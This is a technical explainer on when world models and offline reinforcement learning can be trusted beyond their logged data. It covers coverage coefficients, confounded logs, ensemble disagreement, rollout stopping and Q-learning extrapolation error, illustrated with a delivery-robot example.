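Bounded predictions can still be badly wrong. A model whose predicted stopping distance levels off soon after 9 metres is more dangerous at high speed than one whose prediction keeps growing in a straight line. The guarantee also depends on the training procedure, since Ziomek and colleagues show that, even in a network with the normalising layer, some parameter settings fit the data as well as possible and still give unbounded predictions.

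The training procedure can determine what a network predicts even between two data points. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained 100 identical networks from different random starting points to answer 0 for the input 0 and 1 for the input 1. All of them learned the task, but they disagreed about the inputs in between. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs made them agree much more closely, because it gave them all the assumption that an input near 0 should count as 0, without adding any information about the gap. The members of an ensemble can also agree because they share an assumption, so their agreement is only limited evidence that their prediction is correct.

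### When a world model stops using the action

Nam and colleagues built AnyGoal, published in October 2026, to test world models on new combinations of familiar parts. They set eight new goals in four common simulated tasks, without changing the physics or training the models further. For each goal, they checked that every part on its own, such as the agent's position or its action, stayed within the range and typical density of the training data. They also measured how often the full combination fell where training examples were scarce.

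The table shows how often a planner using each world model reached each of the three new goals in Push-T, the task of pushing a T-shaped block.

| Goal | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | Predictor with true positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push to target (trained) | 84.7% | 84.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Avoid the block | 27.3% | 85.3% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Place it upside down across the target | 46.0% | 32.0% | 40.7% | 70.7% |
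| Push it away | 56.7% | 50.7% | 42.0% | 81.3% |

The first three models work from images. LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model share a basic architecture, but the Sensorimotor World Model also learns to infer which action led from one observation to the next, which encourages it to keep track of what actions change. It did 58 percentage points better on the avoidance goal, but this advantage disappeared when the agent had to handle the block in a new way. Failures were widespread, but DINO-WM did better on one goal, moving a robot's gripper without moving a cube, than on its training task, with 88.7% success against 60%.

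Nam and colleagues also show why training may not remove the shortcut they suspected, in which a model ignores the action. If the behaviour policy always takes the same action in a given situation, a model can ignore the action and still have zero error on every logged step. For example, if the delivery robot always brakes before a sharp bend, a model that always predicts the robot will slow down there fits the logs perfectly, but it will predict the same for a robot that accelerates into the bend. If the dispatcher had sometimes varied the action at random, the shortcut would have produced errors in training.

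If the logs omit what prompted an action, a model can also treat the action as evidence of its cause, as with the dispatcher who watched the wind. For example, if drivers brake for pedestrians whom the recorded history does not show, a model trained on their logs may predict a pedestrian whenever a planner considers braking. According to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), predicting from a logged action is equivalent to predicting the effect of choosing it only if the action carries no information about the world beyond the recorded history. Predicting how a particular past drive would have gone with a different action also requires using what happened on that drive, which is evidence about the road and the other cars. A model that predicts from the earlier history alone omits this evidence.

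### Assumptions that carry over

A model with the right built-in assumption, such as a symmetry, can predict correctly far outside its data. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) built world models in which rotating the scene and the action by any angle rotates the prediction by the same angle. If the world has this symmetry too, the true outcome also rotates by that angle. The difference between the prediction and the true outcome then rotates without changing length, so the error is the same size at every orientation.

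Wang trained such models on a limited range of orientations. Their error at the worst unseen orientation was the same as at the familiar ones (a ratio of 1.00). The error of larger ordinary networks trained without rotated examples rose by a factor of about 13 to 25 in the simulations and 11 on recorded movements of real robot arms. Adding rotated copies of the data reduced these factors to between 1.06 and 1.46.

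The symmetry makes a model as accurate in new orientations as in the ones it was trained on, but no more accurate. In Wang's three-dimensional test, the error was 0.43 in every orientation, on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting that nothing changes. The world must also have the symmetry, and *Certified World Models* (2026) reports that Push-T has it only while the block stays away from the walls of the workspace. Rocha and colleagues add that a built-in symmetry helps only with the changes it describes, so a model that handles every orientation may still extrapolate linearly at speeds beyond the data.

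Known physics can help even more. Aguilar and colleagues predicted planets' orbital periods from orbit size and star mass, training on 1,881 planets close to their stars and testing on 481 more distant ones. A neural network given the raw numbers had an error of 6.9% on planets like those in training and 79.0% on the distant ones. Under Kepler's third law, the logarithms of these quantities lie on a plane. Given the same logarithms, a method that searches for short equations had an error of 2.1% on the distant planets, while a neural network still had an error of 60.9%. For this to work, the same law has to hold where there is no data, and the model has to be able to extrapolate it.

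Few robots obey such a simple law, so researchers build in weaker physical structure. *Structured Latent Dynamics for Long-Horizon Embodied World Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) makes a video model's internal state evolve like a mechanical system, with positions, momenta, a learned energy and friction. Task success on one robot benchmark improved by 2.7% in relative terms, and measures of prediction quality elsewhere improved by 8 to 10%. These gains were on long rollouts, and Chen and colleagues did not test actions missing from the data. The structure should help more where energy and friction govern the motion than where sudden contacts do.

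Pretraining on broad data gives a model assumptions that nobody has to specify by hand. In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a world model that predicts in the visual space of a pretrained video and language model. Planning with it solved 87% of 288 simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions and visuals, compared with an average of 22% for ten fine-tuned models that turn images and instructions directly into robot commands. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict video and actions together generalised to unseen verbs and motions more than twice as well as such models. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a world model pretrained on video controlled robot arms in two laboratories where none of its robot data had been collected.

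These successes come partly from having broader data rather than from extrapolating beyond it. Broad data help when they contain the pattern that a new prediction depends on. Videos of many bridges may show how bridges sag under weight, but they cannot show whether a different bridge has a crack. Pretrained models also remain sensitive to how the input is represented. In the sine experiment, a frozen model pretrained on tables had an error of 226.2% beyond the window when given x, and 0.1% when given the sine and cosine.

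Müller and colleagues treat pretraining as a way of learning a prior, and show how a model with a wrong prior can get worse with more data. Suppose a model assumes that a coin lands heads either 30% or 60% of the time, but the coin is fair. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds in favour of 60% are about 800 to 1, and more tosses make the model more certain of this wrong answer.

Object-centred models represent a scene as a list of separate objects, which should help when familiar properties appear in new combinations. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* with questions about images of objects whose combinations of shape, size and material were absent from training. In one setting of medium difficulty, with a small question-answering network, object-centred representations raised accuracy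 from 58.8% to 71.1%. With more varied training data and a larger network, they scored lower than the alternative, at 82.5% against 85.4%. Answering questions about images is only indirect evidence about predicting motion. For object-centred models to help with dynamics, the world must divide into objects, and the data must cover the rules that govern how those objects affect one another.

### Choosing the assumptions and writing them down

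An assumption is a good candidate if evidence from outside the dataset supports it, such as a physical law, an engineering specification or a separate experiment. How well the model fits its training data is weak evidence. When Aguilar and colleagues built in a period that was wrong by 10%, the model fitted its training data slightly better than with the correct period, but its error beyond the training window was about 30 times as large. That error was still less than half the error with no assumption. But when four inputs all repeated and interacted, treating only some of them as periodic was worse than treating none of them as periodic.

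If the model must predict beyond the logged range of a quantity, holding out the data nearest the edge of that range is a better test. Aguilar and colleagues compared this with cross-validation, which holds out random parts of the same window. Testing near the edge selected the periodic features in all 300 trials with the sine curve. Cross-validation selected them in 81.3% of trials and wrongly chose polynomials in the rest.

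An engineer trains two models to predict the robot's stopping distance, using only stops from speeds up to 2. One takes speed squared as its input, and the other, a ReLU network, takes speed. At speed 3, the ReLU network predicts about 8 metres, while the squared-speed model predicts 9, which matches the logs. This favours the squared-speed model, but the brakes could still behave differently at speed 6.

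Rocha and colleagues argue that built-in structure works only because a person supplied the right structure. Someone can therefore state and defend it. A useful record contains each technical choice rewritten as a claim about the world, as in this example for the robot.

| Entry | Stopping-distance model |
|---|---|
| Input | Speed squared |
| Output | Distance in metres, not transformed |
| Class of functions | Straight line through zero |
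| Claim about the world | The brakes slow the robot equally hard at every speed |
| Where it should hold | Dry, level roads, up to 6 metres per second |
| Evidence from outside the logs | The brake manufacturer's tests |
| Rival model | ReLU network on speed: 27 metres at speed 6, instead of 36 |
| Check near the edge | Trained up to speed 2, correct at speed 3 |
| What would refute it | Longer stops than predicted on a closed track at speed 4 |

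A mechanic who knows nothing about neural networks can object that brakes weaken when hot and name a test that would settle the point. The rival model's prediction differs by nine metres, which shows how much the answer matters. For pretrained models, the record should also name the input format and the pretraining data, as far as they are known.

A record for the bridge would have no entry for the check near the edge, so the prediction would depend entirely on the claim about the world and the evidence from outside the logs.

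## Checking which predictions the data support

The logs contain no crossings of the untried bridge, so counting is enough to show that the data don't support a prediction about crossing it. Most new policies are harder to judge because they depart from the logged behavior a little in many situations, some of which they reach only through their own earlier choices.

### How far a policy departs from the logs

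The concentrability coefficient measures this departure. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of situation and action, between how often the new policy would visit a pair and how often the pair occurs in the data:

C(π) = max over (s, a) of [ share of π's steps spent on (s, a) ÷ share of the data spent on (s, a) ]

The discount factor gives later steps less weight in the policy's share. If the new policy would spend 20% of its steps on a state-action pair that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio of the two shares is 20. Jiang and Xie set the ratio to infinity for any pair that the behaviour policy never produces, and one such pair makes the coefficient infinite.

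The coefficient determines how much data an estimate needs. For one standard way of estimating a policy's total discounted reward from n logged steps, Jiang and Xie show that the error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

V/(1 − γ) · √( C · log(N/δ) / n )

Here V is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of candidate value functions, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. A policy with C = 20 needs 20 times as many logged steps as one with C = 1 for the same guarantee. If C is infinite, no amount of data gives a guarantee. Longer horizons also require more data. V itself grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound 100 times as large, and returning it to its original size takes 10,000 times as much data.

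Like the support, the coefficient describes the process that generates the data, not one particular log. If one trip in a thousand goes over the bridge, a policy that always crosses it has a coefficient of 1,000.

Covering situation-action pairs is much easier than covering whole sequences of actions. In an example from Jiang and Xie, there is only one situation, and the behaviour policy picks between two actions with equal probability. A policy that always picks the first action has a coverage coefficient of 2, but the chance that the log contains twenty first actions in a row, starting at any given step, is about one in a million. A learner that treats every step as the same situation doesn't need that run, because it can combine evidence from different sequences.

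The requirement is also stricter when the data must cover more policies. Suppose the dispatcher sent 90% of trips by the main road, 9% by a side road, 1% by a farm track and none over the bridge. The coefficient is about 1.1 for always taking the main road, 11 for the side road, 100 for the track and infinite for the bridge. A learner that picks the route with the highest estimate needs good estimates of all four, since one lucky trip on the track could make the track look best. This requirement, coverage of all policies, can be practically impossible to meet. Jiang and Xie describe a tree of choices whose branches never rejoin, where the largest coefficient grows with the number of routes for any dataset. Ten successive two-way forks give 1,024 routes, and twenty give more than a million.

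A learner that lowers its value estimates for poorly supported actions needs data that cover only one good policy. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines the coefficient for one policy at a time and notes that its value for the best policy is often much smaller than the maximum over all policies. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) extends the idea to learned dynamics models. If the true dynamics are among the candidate models, its algorithm does about as well as the best policy that the data cover. If the side road is the robot's best covered route, the algorithm is guaranteed to do about as well as taking that road, but not to earn the 8 that the robot would have earned by crossing a sound bridge.

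In practice, people can seldom calculate the coefficient. At the depot they only need to count, because every trip starts there. Later in a trip, the policy's share of steps depends on where its actions lead, which is part of what the learner has to estimate.

### Good coverage of features may not be enough

Assumptions about the form of the answer can make an infinite coefficient finite. Suppose the robot's battery use is a fixed amount plus a rate per kilogram, and half the logged parcels weigh 1 kg and half 3 kg. A 5 kg parcel is outside the support, but the logs contain evidence about both unknowns, the fixed amount and the rate. With φ = (1, weight), Jiang and Xie's measure for linear functions is φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. It is 2 for a 3 kg parcel, 10 for a 5 kg parcel and 65 for a 10 kg parcel. Predictions for the heavier parcels require more data, but a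 finite amount, provided that battery use really is linear in weight.

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that the same reasoning does not carry over to long plans. Even when the value of every policy is a linear function of d known features and the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible, estimating the value of a policy over H steps can take on the order of (d/2)^H samples.

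*A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) reduces the problem to two states. The only action in A leads to B with no reward, and B gives reward r at every step forever. The log contains only the step from A to B. There is one feature, equal to the discount factor γ in A and 1 in B, and the value of each state is this feature multiplied by an unknown number θ. The feature is well covered, since it is clearly above zero in the data. But the Bellman equation for A is γθ = 0 + γθ, which holds for every θ, so even an infinite log would leave the value of A unknown. In ordinary regression, one measured value at A would determine θ. Here, the target for A depends on an estimate of B's value, and the log contains no steps from B.

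Wang and colleagues' construction repeats this dependence at every step. Each of its H levels has d/2 ordinary situations, which the log covers evenly, and one situation missing from the log. The missing situation's features are a blend of the ordinary ones' features, scaled so that its value is √(d/2) times theirs. In every ordinary situation, one action leads to the missing situation on the next level. With d = 8, values therefore double at each level back toward the start, and over ten levels an average final reward of 1/1,024 becomes a value of 1.

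The final rewards in the log are +1 or −1, with an average of either 0 or 1/1,024. To decide whether the policy is worth 0 or 1, the learner has to tell a fair coin from a very slightly biased one, which takes about a million tosses. With twenty levels, it takes about a trillion. The ratio of the policy's visits to the log's visits is infinite in both cases because the missing situations never appear in the log, so the result is about coverage of features, not state-action pairs.

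Finite ratios do not entirely remove the difficulty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) constructs a case in which every policy has a coefficient of at most 16 and the learner has only two value functions to choose from, one of which is correct. For the robot, the first choice is between a job worth 3/8 and a door that opens at random onto one of many rooms. From any room behind the door, the robot wins a prize of 1 with probability 1/4 in some worlds and 1/2 in others. Ignoring discounting, the job is the better choice in the first kind of world and the door is better in the second.

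The log samples rooms evenly, but it includes unmarked rooms that the door never opens onto. Those rooms sometimes lead to another ending, whose reward the log omits. Half of the rooms are behind the door in the first kind of world and a quarter in the second. In both, one-eighth of the logged visits end with the prize, three-eighths with the other ending and half with nothing. Seeing a room once is therefore almost no help in telling the two kinds of world apart, and repeat visits are rare when there are very many rooms. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of situations. The irrelevant data cause the problem, because the learner could read the probability of winning directly from a log that contained only rooms behind the door.

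No policy acting in the world could have produced that log, because it includes rooms that no policy can reach. For data that policies did produce, Foster and colleagues prove a slightly weaker bound. The number of samples must grow with the number of situations, exponentially with the coefficient, or exponentially with the planning horizon, whichever requires the fewest samples.

These are worst cases, and each can be avoided under known conditions. Wang and colleagues show that one simple method works if the data stay close to what the new policy would encounter, although its bound on the squared error multiplies the mismatch factors from every step. Over twenty steps, a factor of 1.2 grows to 38, and a factor of 1.5 to about 3,300. Jiang and Xie's error bound relies on Bellman completeness, which requires that putting any candidate value function into the right-hand side of the Bellman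 equation gives a function that is also a candidate. This condition is hard to guarantee because adding candidates can break it, so a bigger network is not necessarily safer. The overview *A Tutorial* (2025) also lists as unresolved whether it is enough that the candidates include the values of all policies, the data cover one good policy, and a policy produced the data. Its author suspects that it is.

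A log that represents every feature well therefore provides good evidence about the next step, but may not for a fifty-step plan.

### When the logs omit what the dispatcher saw

These results all assume that the behaviour policy chose each action based only on the recorded situation and chance. The dispatcher who watched the wind violates this assumption because the wind wasn't in the log, so predictions can be wrong even for actions that make up half the log.

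Suppose the logs do contain crossings. They cover a thousand trips, half of which took place in wind, but nobody recorded the wind. Taking the bridge is worth 8 on a calm day and 0 on a windy one, when the robot has to turn back. The road is always worth 5. The dispatcher chose the bridge for 90% of the calm trips and 10% of the windy ones.

| Route | Calm trips | Windy trips | Average in the logs | Average if every trip used it |
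|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 450, worth 8 each | 50, worth 0 each | 7.2 | 4 |
| Road | 50, worth 5 each | 450, worth 5 each | 5 | 5 |

A policy learned by taking the logs at face value will always cross. Its predicted average is 7.2 per trip, but its actual average is 4, which is worse than the 6.1 averaged by the dispatcher it was meant to improve on. The data still look excellent by every measure of coverage. Crossings make up half the log, which gives a coefficient of 2, and a million more trips would make the 7.2 estimate more precise without correcting it.

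If the logs also record the wind, the same thousand trips support a policy of crossing only in calm weather, worth 6.5 on average. Choosing the route by coin toss on some trips would also reveal the true average of 4 for always crossing. Without wind data or coin tosses, the logs can give only a range for that average, because they don't show what crossing would have been worth on the 500 trips that went by road. If it could have been anything from 0 to 8, always crossing is worth between 3.6 and 7.6 per trip. The road's value of 5 lies inside that range, so the logs can't show which route is better.

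### Disagreement, density and distance

Since nobody can calculate the coefficient for most real policies, practitioners use scores that a program can compute for each prediction. The most common is the disagreement within an ensemble. Ni and colleagues, who use an ensemble to approximate a probability distribution over possible worlds, define it as the standard deviation of the members' average predictions:

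U(s, a) = std( μ₁(s, a), μ₂(s, a), …, μ_N(s, a) )

Here μₙ(s, a) is the average outcome that member n predicts. Each member can also predict how much outcomes vary around that average. A fair coin's outcomes vary widely, but if every member has learned that the coin is fair, the disagreement U is close to zero. Disagreement is meant to reflect missing data rather than chance.

Disagreement among ensemble members helps show which predictions the data support because training makes the members agree only where there is data. They start from different initial weights and are often trained on slightly different samples of the log. If a state-action pair appears in the log a thousand times, they all learn to predict about the same outcome, but nothing in training removes their initial differences on pairs that never appear.

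However, nothing guarantees that the differences are as large as the error. If y is the true outcome and μ̄ is the average prediction of all the members, then

average of (μₙ − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + U²

Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal errors that all its models share. Suppose five ReLU networks have learned a robot's stopping distance from speeds up to 3 metres per second. At 6 metres per second, they predict 26.6, 26.9, 27.1, 27.1 and 27.3 metres. These predictions differ from their mean by only 0.2 metres on average, but the robot actually needs 36 metres to stop. All five networks continue the curve in a straight line because they share an architecture, so adding fifty more such networks would not expose the error. Adding a single model that takes speed squared as its input would expose it, because that model's prediction would differ clearly from the others.

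Two other scores use only the data, not the model. A density estimate is a learned estimate of how often the data-generating process produces pairs like the new one, and a low value is a warning. A simpler score is the distance from the new pair to its nearest neighbours in the log. Both scores can flag an unfamiliar input even when all the members of an ensemble happen to make similar predictions for it. But they depend on what counts as near. In the sine experiment by Aguilar and colleagues, using sin x and cos x as inputs puts x = 7 next to training data, whether or not the process really repeats. Similarly, a cracked bridge may be very close to a sound one in a log that describes bridges only by length and width.

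### Predicting where a video model will fail

Hansen and Wang published the most detailed test of such scores on a large world model in June 2026. They built a dataset of 65,600 recordings (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated control tasks, with every action and reward recorded. The recordings mix expert play, deliberately disturbed expert play, random actions and human play. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten. The model's tokenizer compresses each frame into a short code and turns codes back into images. A second part predicts the next code from earlier codes and the action. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in a few steps.

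The model was found to fail in three ways. It may redraw an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one, for example by showing a new maze with the walls of a maze from training. It may ignore the action. Over a long rollout, it may drift into an impossible event, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang compute three warning scores, none of which needs extra training or labelled failures. The first measures how much the predicted code changes when it is turned into an image and compressed again. The second measures how much the prediction still changes during the last steps of noise removal. The third measures the spread of repeated predictions made from different random noise. Scenes with a lot of movement raise all three scores, so Hansen and Wang divide each score by the amount of motion.

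On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each score had a rank correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value with actual rollout quality. Hansen and Wang also tested how well the scores identify tasks with two kinds of failure. They counted actions as ignored if shuffling them among examples raised the model's error by less than 10%. They counted a rollout as divergent if it was no closer to the true video than a frozen copy of the last real frame. The table gives the probability that a failing task scores higher than one that doesn't fail, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

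| Score | Action ignored | Rollout divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Change after re-encoding, divided by motion | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability during noise removal, divided by motion | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Spread between noise samples, divided by motion | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to the nearest training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Instability, not divided by motion | 0.752 | 0.854 |
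| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The three scores are clearly better than the alternatives for ignored actions. For divergence, they hardly improve on the amount of motion alone, and the re-encoding score does slightly worse. The definition of failure may be part of the reason, since it is hard to predict better than a frozen frame when little moves, and dividing by a small amount of motion makes a score large. The number of frames does barely better than chance, so it is a poor substitute for measuring coverage. A thousand frames may cover nearly everything a swinging pendulum can do, but they cover very little of a dungeon game.

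Changing the data gives better evidence that coverage matters. Hansen and Wang's even sampling across tasks, which lowered all three warning scores, also improved rollouts on the 200 training tasks by 0.88 decibels on a standard measure of image accuracy. Changing the sampling for the tokenizer alone improved them by 0.42 decibels, and for the predictor alone by 0.68. Rollouts did not improve on the ten unseen tasks, which had no training data to resample. They scored 12.5 decibels below the frozen frame with the new sampling and 12.4 below it without.

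Hansen and Wang then collected 50 new recordings per task in several ways and trained both parts of the model further on each set. One method, which they call curiosity, simulates possible action sequences in the world model and carries out the one with the highest re-encoding score. The table shows the results on the unseen tasks. The task score measures performance when planning with the model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random actions score 0.118.

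| New recordings | Rollout accuracy relative to a frozen frame | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert play | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All combined | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

Data collected by curiosity gave about 90% of the score from expert or human play, without needing a skilled player. Recordings of inaction or random actions (second and third rows) greatly improved the rollouts, but planning went worse than with no new data, so a model's video is not a reliable guide to how well it supports planning. The task scores come from three attempts per task, so small differences between rows mean little.

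Hansen and Wang tested the warning scores on new recordings of familiar tasks, which is a milder test than using actions or tasks outside the data. On the unseen tasks, the average re-encoding score was 3.9 before any further training and between 1.0 and 1.2 after training on the more varied recordings, so it was high where the model failed. But it did not follow the error closely. When they retrained only the predictor, using random actions, the rollouts improved by more than a decibel while the score rose from 3.8 to 4.2. A score of 4 is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it does not give an expected error. A calibrated score would have to match the errors measured later, and a score can rank predictions well without doing so.

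### Stopping a rollout in time

Researchers can also use a score to decide how far to trust a rollout. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) ends an ensemble's imagined sequence when it exceeds either of two limits. The first ends the rollout as soon as it reaches a pair on which the ensemble is too uncertain. The second caps the total uncertainty over the rollout, because small errors accumulate and a check on single steps would miss this. If each step may add at most 0.3 units of uncertainty and the whole rollout at most 1, a sequence that adds 0.1 per step always stays within the first limit but still ends after ten steps.

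Frauenknecht and colleagues used this method to train a small one-wheeled robot to race. After 11 minutes of real driving, its policy clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans with an engineered model. But the robot kept collecting new data between rounds of training, which could correct the model in a way that a fixed log cannot. The method also assumes that the model can represent the true dynamics and that the ensemble is right on average wherever it counts as certain. If the ensemble's members share an error, the second assumption fails, but their predictions still pass both limits.

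Ni and colleagues apply an uncertainty limit in fully offline training, where many other methods subtract a penalty from the reward. Their rollouts routinely run for 64 to 512 steps before stopping. They also found that ensemble uncertainty varies widely within the dataset, from low for common state-action pairs to high for rare ones, with a long tail. A limit set at the dataset's average would therefore reject some pairs that are in the dataset.

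When a rollout stops, the learner still needs a value for the point where it ended. Ni and colleagues use a learned action value, which has extrapolation problems of its own. In a related method for safe robot exploration, Frauenknecht and colleagues treat leaving the region where the model is certain as a failure. If the delivery robot's rollout stops at the entrance to the bridge, the first approach uses another guess about the bridge and the second rules the bridge out, but neither adds evidence about whether the bridge would hold.

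### The checks in order

The checks below start with those that need only people and a spreadsheet and end with those that need the trained model. Confounding comes first because none of the later checks can detect it.

1. **Ask whoever chose the logged actions what they looked at**, and compare the answer with the recorded columns. For an older program, read its inputs. People may leave out cues they used without noticing, so a clean answer is not proof.
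2. **Count the new policy's actions in the logs**, in the situations where it would take them. Count combinations, such as heavy parcels on the bridge, as well as single parts. The count is exact for the first decision. For later ones it misses situations that only the new policy would reach.
3. **Run the policy in the model and measure how far each imagined pair is from the data.** This extends the count to later steps, but it relies on the model to get there. A model that redraws a new maze as an old one will report familiar surroundings.
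4. **Swap the actions and see whether the predictions change.** If they hardly do, the model cannot compare policies. A model that passes may still respond to the action in the wrong way.
5. **Measure disagreement in an ensemble whose members make different assumptions**, such as one network that takes speed and one that takes speed squared. Errors that all the members share remain invisible.
6. **Test the warning score on data held back from the edge of the log.** If the robot's model trains on speeds up to 2, its score should rise at speed 3 by enough to reflect the measured error there. Success at 3 is weak evidence about 6.
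7. **Set the limits for stopping rollouts, and record how many rollouts stop and where.** If most of a plan's predicted reward comes after the point where its rollouts stop, the prediction rests mainly on the value that the learner inserted there.

The untried bridge fails at the second check. The policy in the windy example passes every check except the first.

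## Learning action values from a fixed dataset, and how it fails

A learner can choose between the road and the bridge without a model of either if it has an estimate of each one's value. Q-learning, the best-known method for learning these values, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a, and corrects these estimates one logged step at a time.

### Where an update leaves the data

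For a logged step (s, a, r, s′), Q-learning moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · target

The log contains s, a, r and s′, but not a′. To find the maximum, the learner looks up its estimate for every action available in s′, including actions that nobody took there. If one of those has the highest estimate, that estimate goes into the target, which the learner then treats as if it were an observation. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping.

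Every logged trip of the robot starts and ends at the depot and gives a reward of 5. With γ = 0.9, the target is always 5 plus 0.9 times the higher of Q(depot, road) and Q(depot, bridge). Training corrects Q(depot, road) at every step but never changes Q(depot, bridge), because it only updates the estimates of logged state-action pairs.

### A world where missing actions pay their starting values

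Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, worked out what Q-learning converges to in this case if it stores its estimates in a table with one entry per pair. They define a substitute world with the same situations and actions as the real one. After a pair in the log, each next situation occurs with the same frequency as it did in the log. After a missing pair, the process ends immediately and gives a reward equal to the table's initial value for that pair. They prove that Q-learning on the log converges to the optimal values of the substitute world, provided that it keeps revisiting every logged step and reduces α at a suitable rate.

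If each trip is a single decision with no later rewards, the learned value of the road is 5 and the value of the bridge stays at its starting number. With the same logs, algorithm and bridge, the robot takes the road if the table starts at 4 and crosses the bridge if it starts at 9.

Starting every entry at 0 is cautious only when rewards are positive. If the company records costs instead, and a road trip is worth −5, the untried bridge has the highest value because its entry is still 0.

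When later trips count too, the bridge's starting number also affects the learned value of the road. With γ = 0.9 and a starting number of 40, the road converges to its correct value of 50 and the robot stays on it. With a starting number of 90, the robot plans to cross the bridge on the next trip, so the road converges to 5 + 0.9 × 90 = 86. A thousand logged road trips do not prevent this error, because they determine only the immediate reward of 5.

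### How one error spreads

Fujimoto and colleagues define extrapolation error as the true value of a policy π minus the value that the substitute world gives it. A negative error therefore means that the learner overrates the action. They derive a recursive formula for it, which *Frictional Q-Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2026) restates with both sums written out:

ε(s, a) = Σ [ p(s′ | s, a) − p_log(s′ | s, a) ] · [ r + γ Q_log(s′, π) ] + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · ε(s′, π)

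Both sums run over the possible next situations s′. The true probability of each is p, and its frequency in the log is p_log. Q_log(s′, π) is the learned value of continuing with π from s′, and ε(s′, π) is the error in that value. The first sum is the error that arises at this step because the frequencies of what follows the action in the log differ from the true probabilities. Each difference is weighted by the learned value of the next situation. The second sum is the error carried back from later steps.

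The formula comes from writing the Bellman equations for the real and substitute worlds and subtracting one from the other. For example, take the robot with a starting number of 90, and suppose the bridge is sound, so that always crossing it is worth 80.

1. In the real world, a crossing pays 8 and returns the robot to the depot, where the learner expects 90. This makes 8 + 0.9 × 90 = 89.
2. In the substitute world, a crossing pays 90 and everything ends. The first sum is therefore 89 − 90 = −1.
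3. The robot then crosses again, so the second sum is 0.9 times the same error. Solving ε = −1 + 0.9ε gives ε = −10, which matches the difference between 80 and 90.
4. For the road, the log is accurate and the first sum is 0. The road still inherits an error of 0.9 × (−10) = −9, which is the difference between its true value of 77, if the robot crosses ever after, and the learned 86.

An error of 1 at a single step has grown to 10 because the policy repeats the step and the effective horizon is ten trips. The robot happens to choose correctly here, but if the bridge were weak, its learned values would still be 90 and 86, and it would make the wrong choice.

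Longer horizons also increase the value that multiplies the error in the first sum. Kim and Lee point out that bounds on extrapolation error therefore grow with 1/(1 − γ)². Jiang and Xie's error bound grows in the same way.

Missing pairs are the most obvious source of the error, but Fujimoto and colleagues name two more. First, when outcomes are random, a few examples may give the wrong odds. If the log has only one crossing and it succeeded, the bridge in the substitute world will always hold, even if the real one holds on 70% of trips. Second, a network trained on uniform samples from the log fits common pairs best, although the new policy may depend on rare ones. Giving rare pairs more weight can help with this second problem, but it can't help when a pair is missing from the log.

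Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, a policy has no extrapolation error under any reward function if and only if the log contains at least one example of every state-action pair the policy meets. Their remedy, batch-constrained learning, builds on this result by keeping the policy close to pairs in the log.

### Why the best-looking action is usually overrated

An unsupported estimate can be too low as easily as too high. Taking the maximum is what turns errors in both directions into overestimation.

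Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the learner's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.54 too high on average, because an estimate with a large positive error is more likely to be the highest. The figure is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) simulated this case in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* and showed that the bias grows with the number of actions. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on the bias of Q-learning in a simple problem, where noisier rewards and more actions also increase the bias.

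Bootstrapping then passes the bias on. If the same bias of 1.54 arises in every situation and action values are already too high by b on average, the next target is too high by γ(b + 1.54). The values stop rising when b = γ(b + 1.54), which gives b = 1.54γ/(1 − γ). That is about 14 for γ = 0.9 and about 152 for γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can collect a discounted total of more than 100 at γ = 0.99, so errors of 1% of that maximum push the estimates well above any achievable return.

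The calculation assumes equally good actions and fresh, independent errors everywhere. A clearly superior action reduces the bias, because it usually has the highest estimate despite the errors. Independence matters less, and van Hasselt and colleagues prove a lower bound on the bias that holds however the errors depend on each other. If the errors of m equally good actions average to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), which is one third for ten actions and C = 1.

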